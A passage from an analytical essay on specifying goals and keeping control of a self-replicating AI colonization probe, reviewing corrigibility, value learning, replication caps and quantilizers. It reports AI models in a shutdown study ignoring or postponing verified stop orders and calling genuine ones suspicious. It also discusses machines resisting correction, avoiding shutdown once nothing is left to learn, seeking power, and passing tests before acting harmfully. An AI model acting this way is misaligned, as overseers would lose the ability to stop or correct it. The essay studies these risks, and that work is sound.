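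The method also imposes a large penalty for building any machine that isn't corrigible. The designers need to know which actions would create one, and Hudson leaves a full definition for later work. He also warns that a machine may do great damage before an update arrives, or block updates by accident. On the example mission, interference from a new power line might keep the receiver from picking up Earth's signal. The converted goal gives the machine no reason to hide a mistake from Earth, but it doesn't make the machine spend power on reporting one unless the original goal already did so.

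In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five goals, with higher ones normally overriding lower ones: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Any machine the system creates inherits the whole list. Under the first goal, the system loses points whenever it acts without approval. If its overseers were 10 light-years away, each request for approval would take at least 20 years to answer, so the system could complete at most 50 steps in 1,000 years if each step depended on the previous answer.

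Nayebi's guarantee also weakens over time, because his upper limit on the chance of a violation contains a factor that grows with the number of steps. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, this factor is about 10 after 10 steps and 2.3 million after 1,000. The true risk may be far lower, but over centuries the limit would be too high to be of much use.

He also proves that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary machine, after an attacker has altered it, will ever stop being corrigible. An attacker could build a machine that misbehaves only if some other computer program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can predict whether a program will finish for every program. Inspectors can still check a limited number of steps, and designers may be able to prove a particular machine safe, but an inspector at the target could not certify that every altered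 successor will always stay corrigible.

### Whether the order is genuine

A machine that obeys every order is easy to hijack, so it needs a way to check that orders come from its owners. The usual method is a digital signature. The sender signs the message with a secret key, and the machine checks the signature with a matching public key that can't produce new signatures.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models treat signed orders to stop. The researchers inserted the orders into records of programming work and let seven models check the signatures, in 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in the three collections of tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one collection. Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still carried on. Kimi K3, for example, once verified a stop order, then postponed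 it because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

Without signatures, the models more often ignored genuine stop orders or obeyed false ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored 23% of the unsigned genuine orders in the same collection where it had obeyed every signed one. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop orders in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine orders, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen stopped for none of them, but it also ignored almost half of the genuine orders.

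Digital signatures have to last much longer on an interstellar mission. A scheme that nobody can break at launch may be easy to break in year 150, and an attacker could then send orders in Earth's name. The designers could instead give Earth and the probe the same list of single-use secret codes. With the right method, no amount of computing power would let an outsider forge a message. But every successor to the probe would need the list to check its orders, so any successor whose goals had drifted could forge orders to the others.

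People can also lose keys or have them stolen. Suppose nine institutions each hold one, and the machine obeys any order signed by enough of them. Suppose also that each institution has a 50% chance of still having its key after 150 years, and that each key has a 10% chance of having been copied by the same thief.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough institutions still have their keys | Chance that the thief can forge an order |
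|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 91% | 5% |
| 5 of 9 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 9% | 0.0003% |

With a threshold of three, two rival groups could also send valid orders that contradict each other. The institutions could replace lost keys by signing an order that appoints new holders, but a single forged order could give the forger permanent control of the system.

### Whether the sender has the right to give it

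A valid signature on a correction proves only that somebody used the right key. In year 150, the signer could be the launch agency's lawful successor or a dictatorship that has seized its archive. Hudson warns that a machine open to changes in its goal can end up serving "limited private interests". Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a machine can obey perfectly and still leave people worse off.

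The designers could have the machine judge legitimacy itself, for example by obeying only a government that most people on Earth accept. But the machine would have to rely on broadcasts from Earth, which the same dictatorship could control. The designers would also have to define acceptance in a way that applies to political systems that don't exist yet.

Discretion of this kind is especially risky in a machine that stands to lose from correction, because it can always find something irregular about an order. Biyani and colleagues found a small-scale version of this in one collection of tasks, where 39% of the responses that failed to comply called the stop order suspicious, yet few of the models that gave this reason had used the signature check. Most of these cases came from Qwen. A stated reason may not be the real one, and a designer reading such a reply from 10 light-years away could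 not tell a careful machine from one making excuses.

### Overseers at the target

Overseers at the settlement could answer in seconds. In the earlier example of an incomplete goal, they would have had years to step in. They could also inspect the site and read the instruments themselves, which would bring them closer to meeting Garber and colleagues' condition that the overseer observes everything the machine observes.

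No adults live at the target when the probe arrives. If the first children are born in year 110, they turn 20 in year 130. By then the machine has chosen the site, built most of what they depend on, and taught them how to read the instruments. Garber and colleagues argue that a person who doesn't consider why the machine is asking can make worse decisions with more information, so even a machine that shares her goals may have reason to withhold some from her.

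A second AI could begin checking the first on arrival. It would help most if a different team had built it differently. If half of all errors came from assumptions that both machines share, the second AI would miss those, and catching 90% of the rest would mean catching only 45% overall. Its own goal could also be wrong, and correcting that would take another 20-year exchange with Earth. Giving the second AI the power to enforce limits on the first raises separate design problems.

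Local overseers could be allowed to pause anything irreversible, such as altering embryos, without stopping the farms or air supply, while only Earth could change the system's goal. A pause in year 131 would limit the embryo programme to its first children. But a settlement that waited for Earth each time could resolve only five such questions in a century, and its residents might not accept the arrangement for long. They would have a strong claim to decide for themselves, since they would live with the result and know far more about their own planet.

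If the designers let the settlers make the final decision, the settlers can correct mistakes that Earth can't see, but they can also preserve mistakes that have shaped them. For example, by year 157, many of the adults who help make decisions about the embryo programme would be the placid people it was designed to produce.

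## Leaving the system to work out the goal

A correction from Earth takes 10 years to reach the example mission, and the machine may have reason to resist it. Designers could instead launch the machine without a finished goal and give it a method for finding one. This approach is called value learning, and it involves inferring what people want from evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) returns to Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine, and concludes that designers should build machines that reliably arrive at the right purpose rather than put in a specific one. Researchers have tested some value learning methods on robots in grid worlds and on a builder in a video game, but the more ambitious methods exist only as sketches.

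The simplest version resembles teaching a computer to recognise cats. Nobody can write a formal rule for spotting a cat in a video, but programmers can train a learning system on many labelled pictures. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers doing the same with outcomes. The machine receives descriptions of settlements marked good or bad and infers a rule for scoring new ones. But many rules fit the same examples. If all the good examples contain smiling people, the machine may learn to give high scores to anything human-shaped that appears happy, and then mass-produce animatronic figures.

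To avoid this, the machine would have to identify what its examples leave unclear and ask about it. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation. The programmers have long since lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy figures need brains. A probe 10 light-years away could send all its questions at once, but it would wait another 20 years for the answer to any follow-up.

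### Treating the written goal as a clue

Inverse reward design needs less conversation. The machine receives a written goal, a description of the situations its designers had in mind, and a range of goals they might have meant. It then works out which of those goals would explain what they wrote.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a goal that works well on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava, which her goal doesn't mention. A robot that takes the goal literally may drive into it. A robot that treats the goal as evidence of what Alice wants would consider that she might hate lava or might not care about it. Her goal gives no evidence either way, because both possibilities lead to the same behaviour on maps without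 lava. Since she might hate it, the robot drives around the lava.

In the formal version, a goal is a list of weights, $w$, on features $\phi$ of the robot's path, such as the distance it travels over grass. The chance that designers with true goal $w$ would write the goal $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E[\,w^{\top}\phi \mid \text{a robot follows } \tilde w \text{ in the training setting}\,]\right)$$

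Designers are likely to write a given goal if following it in the training setting would serve their true goal well. The number $\beta$ is the machine's estimate of how good its designers are at writing goals. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true goal, given the written goal.

On a new planet, the equivalent of the lava could be a grey crust that covers the flattest land and grows a few millimetres a year. The designers listed only rock, ice and sand. A site on bare rock is worth 6. A site on the crust is worth 15 if the designers would have been glad to use it, 10 if they wouldn't have cared, and 5 if they would have wanted the machine to leave it alone. If these are equally likely, the average is 10, and a machine that maximises expected value builds on the crust. The caution comes from a separate rule, choosing the plan with the best worst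 case, under which the machine builds on the rock because 6 is more than 5.

The same rule could catch the headcount error. In the trials, the large populations were also the thriving ones, so the machine should treat both size and thriving as possible meanings of its orders.

| Plan | Score if the goal is headcount | Score if the goal is thriving | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary residents | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
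| A million redesigned residents | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000 |

A machine that uses the average redesigns the residents, while one that uses the worst case leaves them as they are. But this depends on the units. If headcount is in millions, the worst case is 0.01 for ordinary residents and 1 for redesigned ones, so the second machine chooses the redesign too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that where each scale puts zero causes a similar problem. If zero is set at the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. If it is set at typical behaviour in training, the robot tries to repeat that behaviour. The second choice worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. A probe with that setting might keep building the Moon habitats it built in its trials.

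In the experiments, 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robots entered it less often than the literal ones, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. They did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the program could label lava as a target. Similarly, a probe that had to classify the crust as rock, ice or sand might discard its uncertainty about the crust before it started planning.

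The method can make its first inference without contacting Earth, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Without those questions, a worst-case planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the crust produced oxygen that the settlers could breathe, the probe might never use it. Almost everything at the target would be new, so a probe that avoided everything new could hardly build a settlement.

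The designers still have to specify the range of possible goals. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the machine has starting probabilities for the possible goals and a practical way to update them. That is a large assumption for a settlement, because no evidence can lead the machine to a goal whose starting probability was zero.

### Learning from people on the spot

In an assistance game, the machine learns by working with people instead of interpreting a document. The person and the machine share one payoff, which depends on a quantity $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. It watches what she does, updates its probabilities and chooses actions that should help her. If it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her rather than for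 itself.

Because the payoff is shared, the person also has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which she makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she makes two of what she likes best, staples, the robot infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51.

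*AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps to build a structure without seeing the plan. There are about $10^{400}$ possible structures. Working with a simulated person on structures that were not in its training, the assistant completed about 27% of the goal itself, which shows that the method can cope with a vast number of possible goals. However, each goal is a finished building that the person can already picture, and few people could picture a thriving settlement so exactly.

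The person also has to be available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse an apprenticeship in which the machine first learns from her and then works alone. They prove that its best policy when working alone is to maximise the average of the goals it still considers possible. In the example mission, it works alone from launch. The engineered algae from the off-switch example had an average value of +1, so with nobody to ask, the machine releases them.

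The Founder can resume learning once there are children at the target, but it is also raising them, so it could influence what they want. The game assumes that $\theta$ never changes. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a value learner as selecting the values it will come to have. A Founder that raised settlers to want very little would be selecting an easy goal for itself. The basic game also includes only one person. Ten thousand settlers would disagree with one another, so designers would have to add a rule for combining their wishes.

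Even one settler may not have a complete ranking for the machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some values can't be compared, the function the machine is trying to estimate doesn't exist. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that forcing a person to choose between incomparable options makes her look irrational. A settler forced to choose between preserving the native microbes and clearing land for farms might give different answers on different days. The machine could take this as poor judgement and consult her less. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the machine must allow for incomplete preferences. It would then need another rule for cases where the settler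 can't choose.

### Errors in the learner

A machine can learn only within the framework that its programmers give it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always takes the risky action, whatever it has learned about $\theta$ and whatever people tell it.

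In 5% of cases the machine is faulty, $\theta$ is 1, and people lose 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The best possible result in the other 95% is 2, which adds at most 1.9, so on average people would be better off without the machine. A shutdown option doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey, because the same wrong sign affects that decision.

Testing whether the machine understands people may not reveal such a fault. In one proposed test, the machine follows human instructions for a while and takes over only if it can predict them accurately. Carey describes a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. After seeing people repeatedly choose the good action, it predicts their choices perfectly but then carries out the bad one. A Founder might similarly class both sleep and sedation as "resting". After a year of watching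 parents put their children to bed, it would pass the test and then sedate the children every night.

Because of such faults, Carey wants shutdown to depend only on a small, verified part of the program. The reversed sign in his examples is a deliberately crude error that a real programmer would probably catch. Subtler errors in the starting probabilities or the model of human behaviour could have the same effect and be much harder to find.

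### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Even a machine without such errors may stop deferring to people. Suppose it believes the settlers are equally likely to want a single city or many villages. Building a compromise is worth 0.4 whichever they want. Stepping aside is worth 0.6, because the settlers would build what they want, but less skilfully than the machine. The machine does best by keeping control, watching the settlers until it knows which they prefer, and building that itself, which is worth 0.9.

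Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues against relying on a machine's uncertainty about its goal to keep it under control. Once the machine has learned all it expects to learn from people, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as if its goal were fixed. Even before then, if it can foresee that it will eventually want to run the settlement without interference, it has a reason to avoid shutdown.

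Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine which has correctly learned what the settlers want should be allowed to act on it. If the settlers want to govern themselves, the machine has learned that too, and building the city against their will would not be worth 0.9. This is a good reply if the true goal was among those the machine considered. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the case where it was not, with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. People can tell it that they prefer blue, but it has no way to learn that they don't want the paperclips.

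Arbital argues that designers don't yet know how to write starting probabilities that would lead a machine to the right goal once it has seen all the evidence. If they knew how, they would have little need for the machine to accept correction. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether designers can, before launch, include the true goal, or something close enough, among the goals the machine considers.

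Distance makes the problem worse because people on Earth would be only one of the probe's many sources of information. It could also carry a library of human history and watch the settlers every day. In their earlier off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch and learn from those sources before deciding what to do. *The Veto Variable* also cites work showing that when people make mistakes, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders.

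Designers could try to keep the machine uncertain by making it distrust its evidence. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that excess uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available. A machine planning a whole settlement has a very large number of actions to choose from.

### What people would want if they knew more

The proposals so far take evidence from people as they are. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal of the same name for a very capable AI, based on what people would want under better conditions. In LessWrong's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. Someone who knows that the diamond is in box B can predict that Fred would ask for B if he knew this too.

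In the full proposal, described in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the machine predicts what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It repeats the prediction for humanity as a whole and forms its goal function from the wishes that converge. The machine needs a detailed model of people but no continuing contact with them, so distance is much less of a problem than for assistance games.

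The proposal leaves much for the designers to specify. They have to decide whose wishes count, and whether the settlers join that group as they are born. They also have to define the idealisation, since a Fred who learned more by spending 20 years in a monastery might end up wanting different things from a Fred who spent them in a physics laboratory. Finally, they need a test for convergence and a rule for what to do when people still disagree, because a machine that counted only unanimous wishes might have almost nothing to do.

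Arbital argues that writing such a procedure could still be easier than writing a complete list of human values, but it also expresses doubt that anyone could write extrapolated volition as a simple function of what the machine observes. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) precisely specifies a related goal. He described it as the first he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if pursued without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

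### Asking strangers for a goal

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) suggests a fallback for designers who can't specify extrapolated volition in time. He names it after the desperate long pass in American football. The machine would follow the lead of AIs that other civilisations may have built elsewhere in the universe or in other universes. Some of those civilisations might have given their AIs good values, and some of the AIs might be kind to strangers.

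The earliest version told the machine to copy whatever it believed alien AIs would build, which requires a measure of similarity. A crude physical comparison could wrongly rate a large person as more like a cylinder of the same size and mass than like a small person. In another version, the machine imagines sending an alien AI a message that describes the machine's situation and asks for a program to run. It predicts the reply and acts on it without ever sending the message. The designers would have to specify how to recognise an AI within the machine's model of the world, how to pose the imaginary question, and how to work out what would have happened if the AI had received the message.

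Bostrom's main version relies on acausal trade, a bargain between parties that never communicate and act only on predictions of each other. The designers give their machine the goal of having other AIs create a "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte file. An alien AI would need almost no resources to make the file. In return, the machine gives the alien AI some influence over what happens locally, and a friendly one might use that influence to help the people there.

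He adds this wish to whatever goal the designers were already trying to install:

$$U = U_1(1 + \gamma U_2) + \varepsilon U_2 \qquad (U_1 \ge 0)$$

$U_1$ is the original goal, which may have gone wrong, $U_2$ is the fraction of alien AIs that make the cookie, and $\gamma$ sets how much the cookie matters. The tiny $\varepsilon$ gives the cookie some value even if $U_1$ is zero. With $\gamma = 0.1$, Bostrom calculates that a failed machine that wants only paperclips and controls 100 billion galaxies would give up a billion of them to raise $U_2$ by one percentage point, but his formula gives about 100 million. If alien AIs capture 1% of that gain, 1% of them have any friendly values, and those values control 1% of their decisions, people would still get about 100 galaxies, rather than the 1,000 he reports.

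The cookie has to be hard for a human-level civilisation to guess but easy for an advanced AI, and nobody should produce it by accident. The human genome does not meet these conditions. No alien AI could guess it in a small universe. If the universe were big enough for another species to share it, so many species would be using their own genomes as cookies that an alien AI could make almost any genome and find a species willing to trade for it.

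The designers also have to decide which alien AIs count. If each one counts equally, an AI can gain influence by making copies of itself, so they need a filter for AIs of independent origin. They also need to limit the number of potential partners, because if influence is split among too many, each share won't be worth the resources a file takes. All this assumes that suitable AIs exist and that acausal trade works, and nobody has established either. The plan would suit a remote colonization system because it needs no message from Earth, but the settlers would be living by the system's guess about what alien AIs would advise.

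### Orders that follow the frontier

The most modest way to leave a goal open is to send the probes first and the goal later. In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that this would barely slow colonisation. He compared two civilisations that start colonising at about the same time. One wants to create rich, happy lives, and the other, the "Locusts", wants only to expand. By his argument, if the first civilisation sends its goal later, the Locusts would gain almost no speed from carrying only what they need to spread.

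Shulman replied that any fast probe needs an AI, star charts and technical knowledge, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions about what to do after colonisation might add one part in a billion to that. They could specify the goal, or merely require the probes to obey orders "traveling behind the frontier of colonization". The engines, shielding and factories would weigh far more than the data, so he put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts took to travel 10 billion light-years, probes carrying instructions would travel 9,999,999,999.99, a delay of about four days near light speed.

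The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race ends long before such a small handicap would let the Locusts surround their rivals. The happier civilisation can expand as fast as the Locusts at first, then build settlements in each region once it is too far behind the frontier to help with the race.

In the comments, one reader thought that holding back resources until the race was over would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient person. Another reader asked how anyone would program a probe to maximise welfare, and whether the Locusts would build more probes. Shulman replied that choosing the goal was a separate problem, and that both civilisations could build probes equally fast until the time came to switch.

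A third reader worried about changes to the probes' goals, the resources needed to defend captured stars, and whether anybody would pay for happiness that brought them no benefit. They also wondered whether the probes might suffer, for example when they ran out of energy. Shulman expected most of the probes' mass to go into engines, fuel and shielding, leaving little computing power that could support suffering. Someone else found it bizarre to dictate values to beings billions of years in the future, who would know better what they wanted. This is a serious objection to sending a finished goal, but it partly supports sending orders later.

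Shulman's figures show that storing an instruction takes few resources, but even a short instruction can be very hard to write. "Obey later orders" requires defining whose orders count and providing a way to authenticate them, as any correction from Earth would. It also needs a default until those orders arrive. In his scenario, the default is to expand at nearly full speed, which may mean dismantling planets before anyone has asked whether something lives on them. The plan suits empty star systems much better than the example mission's settlement, where children need decisions every day.

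### Whether capable reasoners would agree

The starting goal would matter less if any sufficiently capable machine eventually reached the same values. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. On this view, two civilisations that had never met could both discover that slavery is wrong, just as they would both discover that 17 is a prime number. A machine that reasoned better than its designers might then notice a moral mistake in its instructions.

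It is less clear that better reasoning would correct moral beliefs. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines arguments that human moral beliefs are suspect because evolution shaped them. For example, natural selection would favour caring for one's children whether or not there were any moral truth about it. Dale and Saad find that such arguments make it harder even to say what it means to align an AI with the right values. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which different moral views share influence. A machine without human evolutionary history might escape the bias, but one that learned morality from human writing would probably inherit it. Agreement among several such machines might show only that they had been trained on the same texts.

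Even a machine that discovered the moral truth might not act on it. Soares notes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that made them without adopting its aim. The headcount machine could likewise conclude that redesigning its residents is wrong and do it anyway.

Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If so, a machine without that motivation wouldn't be making moral judgements. But it could still predict every judgement a good person would make and ignore them all, so whether it truly understands morality would make little difference to the residents.

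Designers who believe in convergence could make the machine's goal to do whatever is right. Suppose they assign a 50% chance to there being moral facts, a 50% chance to the machine finding them, and a 10% chance to its acting on them without being told to. The chance that all three hold is 2.5%. If the instruction raises the last figure to 90%, the overall chance rises to 22.5%. The designers would also need to specify what "right" refers to, and what the machine should do if the word refers to nothing. If the machine found that it was right to leave the planet's microbes undisturbed, it would abandon the settlement they had built it to establish.

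## Limits and prohibitions built in before launch

Designers who can't define a thriving settlement may still be able to list things the colonization system must never do. They could cap the number of copies it builds, have it stop once the settlement is good enough, or forbid it to take other people's star systems. A limit helps only if the designers can state it precisely and the system's successors inherit it. Nobody has tested such limits on a machine that copies itself, so the evidence comes from engineering proposals, cell biology, decision theory and essays on how people might govern space.

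### Counting the copies

The simplest limit is a maximum number of rounds of copying. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, bases one on human cells, most of which can divide only about 50 times. The telomeres that protect the ends of their chromosomes lose 50 to 200 units of DNA at each division, and the cell stops dividing when they get too short. Ellery's machine stores its building instructions in a block of magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells. It physically removes one cell from the tail before making copies, and each copy gets the shortened tail. Once the tail is gone, the machine can't reproduce.

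If every machine makes two copies per generation and keeps working itself, the population triples each time. It reaches 1.6 million after 13 generations and 282 billion after 24, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy. (Ellery gives 424 billion, which counts surviving parents again in every generation.)

A limit on generations also limits distance. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, estimates that probes making hops of up to 100 light-years would need about 1,000 generations to explore the Galaxy. A tail of 24 cells would stop them within 2,400 light-years. A tail of 1,000 cells would let them finish, but it would also permit 3¹⁰⁰⁰ machines, too many for the tail to limit their numbers in practice. Designers could instead give the first probe a quota of a million descendants to divide among its copies, which would divide their shares in turn. The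 total would then stay within a million even if no machine had a count of the others.

Ellery points out a weakness in his own scheme. The machine needs a second counter to make exactly two copies per generation, and if that counter sticks, the machine can keep copying itself without shortening its tail any further. He compares this to cancer. Most cancers switch on an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and another 10–15% lengthen them by copying DNA from one telomere to another. His last safeguard is a stored computer virus that activates if the machine starts a third copy. The virus rewrites the machine's neural networks so that they only output their own settings. He considered setting every connection to zero instead, but tiny metal whiskers might grow across the broken circuits and reconnect them.

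Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* gives a reason to doubt that runaway replication is realistic, because such machines could spread only as far as there were resources. This limit is less reassuring for a colonization system, whose resources include whole planets.

A copy is also hard to define. Barlow's replicator is a collection of exploring robots, a slow assembler and a factory. If a factory made every part of another factory but a robot fitted the last bolt, it would be unclear whether the factory had copied itself. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether a machine might run away or fall into the wrong hands. Successors inherit Ellery's counter if they are made by the standard copying procedure. But a Founder able to design new machines could design one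 without the counter, and would have a reason to if its goal rewarded more probes.

### Less capable machines

Barlow thinks it might be better to limit the intelligence of the probes, even if people could build machines as intelligent as themselves. Working out what an asteroid is made of, and whether a robot can carry the material to a factory, takes skill but little general judgement. He would also let only a few of the probes reproduce. After the first million or so systems, each branch of the expansion would send out about ten full probes and many reduced ones that would explore, report and eventually run out of fuel. If few systems deserved a second visit, this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000.

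Every 100 years, the colonies nearest Earth would ask, "Shall we continue?" If they received no positive answer for 1,000 years, they would send out an order to stop building probes. This is a good rule because silence stops the expansion. It also suits Barlow's slow probes, which travel at 1% of light speed. Each generation takes 11,000 years, with 10,000 to travel 100 light-years and 1,000 for building, so an order would reach colonies 10,000 light-years away within one generation.

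However, Barlow's colonies have no human population, whereas a Founder that raises children needs broad judgement. Intelligence also has no agreed unit in which to set a limit. A limited machine would probably build limited successors, but Barlow wants colonies to accept software updates, which he admits would make them more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) describes what he calls bounded growth, in which a civilisation launches about one probe a year for 10,000 years and each successful probe produces two or three more. Within a few million years there are between a million and a billion outposts, and the launching civilisation keeps "termination authority on each node". But growth by a constant factor has no natural limit. If 10,000 probes doubled each generation, they would pass a billion after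 17 generations. The limit has to come from the termination authority or from the local audits he also mentions, and he doesn't explain how either would work. An order from Earth to shut down an outpost would face the same delays and resistance as any other correction.

### Stopping at good enough

A cap on copies doesn't limit what each machine does at its own star. Designers could instead change the decision rule so that the machine doesn't pursue its goal as far as it can. One option is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any plan that reaches a set level. The machine might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of 10,000 people living well in year 300. This rule is precise once somebody has defined living well, but the plan that a maximiser would choose also qualifies, and the machine might find it first. A plan to build a successor that maximises the population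 might also qualify, since the population would pass 10,000 and keep growing.

Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful rule, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. She was concerned about programs that would, for example, make money on the stock market regardless of whether they caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that competent engineers might write. It ranks those plans by its goal function and picks one at random from the top fraction, $q$, so it chooses any given plan at most $1/q$ times as often as the engineers would.

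Among a million plans, one might be a disaster that scores highest because of a mistake in the goal, such as counting residents but not measuring how well they live.

| Rule | Average rank among the engineers' plans | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | 50th percentile | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 95th percentile | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 99.5th percentile | 1 in 10,000 |
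| Pick the highest score | The top | Certain |

The machine gets most of the benefit of a good plan with a small part of the risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to faulty measurements. Its agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and does well if few of the readings are corrupt. If 1,000 building sites look excellent, but five of them only because their sensors are broken, the agent has a 0.5% chance of picking one of those five, while a maximiser would always pick one if it had the highest reading.

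The protection weakens with each successive decision. A machine that picks from the top 10% six times in a row can make a particular sequence of choices a million times as likely as the engineers would, which cancels the protection in the example. The machine could instead pick one complete plan for the next thousand years, but nobody could write such a plan before seeing the planet. The base distribution is also a problem, because no engineer has settled another star system. Forethought says in a discussion on its newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

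Quantilizers might also seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that under many decision rules, including quantilization, machines tend to choose outcomes that keep more options open, whichever of most possible goals they have. Its proofs use quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, as does the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), so starting from cautious human plans might give better results. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* objects that quantilizers still depend on a utility function, and explores designs without one. The designers of such a machine would have to specify its targets and safety conditions directly.

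### A small goal with endless precautions

A limited goal does not necessarily lead to limited behaviour. Suppose the goal function is 1 if at least 10,000 people are living well at the target in year 300, and 0 otherwise. A 10,001st resident adds nothing to the score, but the machine's expected score equals its probability of success. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and each extra layer of protection halves it, ten layers bring it to about one in 100,000 and 30 layers to about one in 100 billion. The chance never reaches zero, so a machine that maximises its expected score will keep adding protection indefinitely.

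Such a machine might take apart moons to build spare habitats and post guards around the neighbouring stars. It would also have reason to treat people on Earth as a threat, since they might order a change of plan. It could even go on checking its count of 10,000 indefinitely, because its sensors might be wrong and adding more would make the count slightly more certain.

Designers could tell the machine to stop once it estimates a 99% chance of success, but this brings back the satisficer's problem, because many drastic plans meet that threshold. They could also limit the metal and energy it uses, if they can make what its helpers use count towards the same limit.

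Another idea is to make shutdown the machine's final goal, so that it has little reason to protect anything for long. One critic objected that such a machine might still build successors that lack this goal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein replied that an AI creating a successor would face the same control problem that people do, and so would want the successor to seek shutdown too. That is plausible for a machine that expects to keep running alongside its successor, but one that is about to shut down has little reason to care what its successor does. A settlement that depended on the machine for air also couldn't let it shut down.

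### Penalties for side effects

A limit on metal protects only metal. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover things the designers forgot to list. In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a method called attainable utility preservation, which scores an action $a$ as

$$R(a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,Q_i(a) - Q_i(\text{do nothing})\,\right|$$

$R(a)$ is the action's value for the main goal. Each $Q_i$ measures how well the machine could still achieve some other goal afterwards, and those other goals can be chosen almost arbitrarily. The number $\lambda$ scales the penalty. An action loses points if it greatly raises or lowers the machine's ability to achieve these other goals, so the penalty discourages both wrecking things and gathering power.

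Suppose building a habitat from an asteroid is worth 10 and changes the average $Q_i$ by 2, while stripping the planet for material is worth 15 and changes it by 12. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 8 and 3, so the machine builds the habitat and leaves the planet alone. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, it strips the planet, and if $\lambda$ is above 5, it does nothing. The designers would have to choose a value between 0.5 and 5 before anyone had surveyed the planet.

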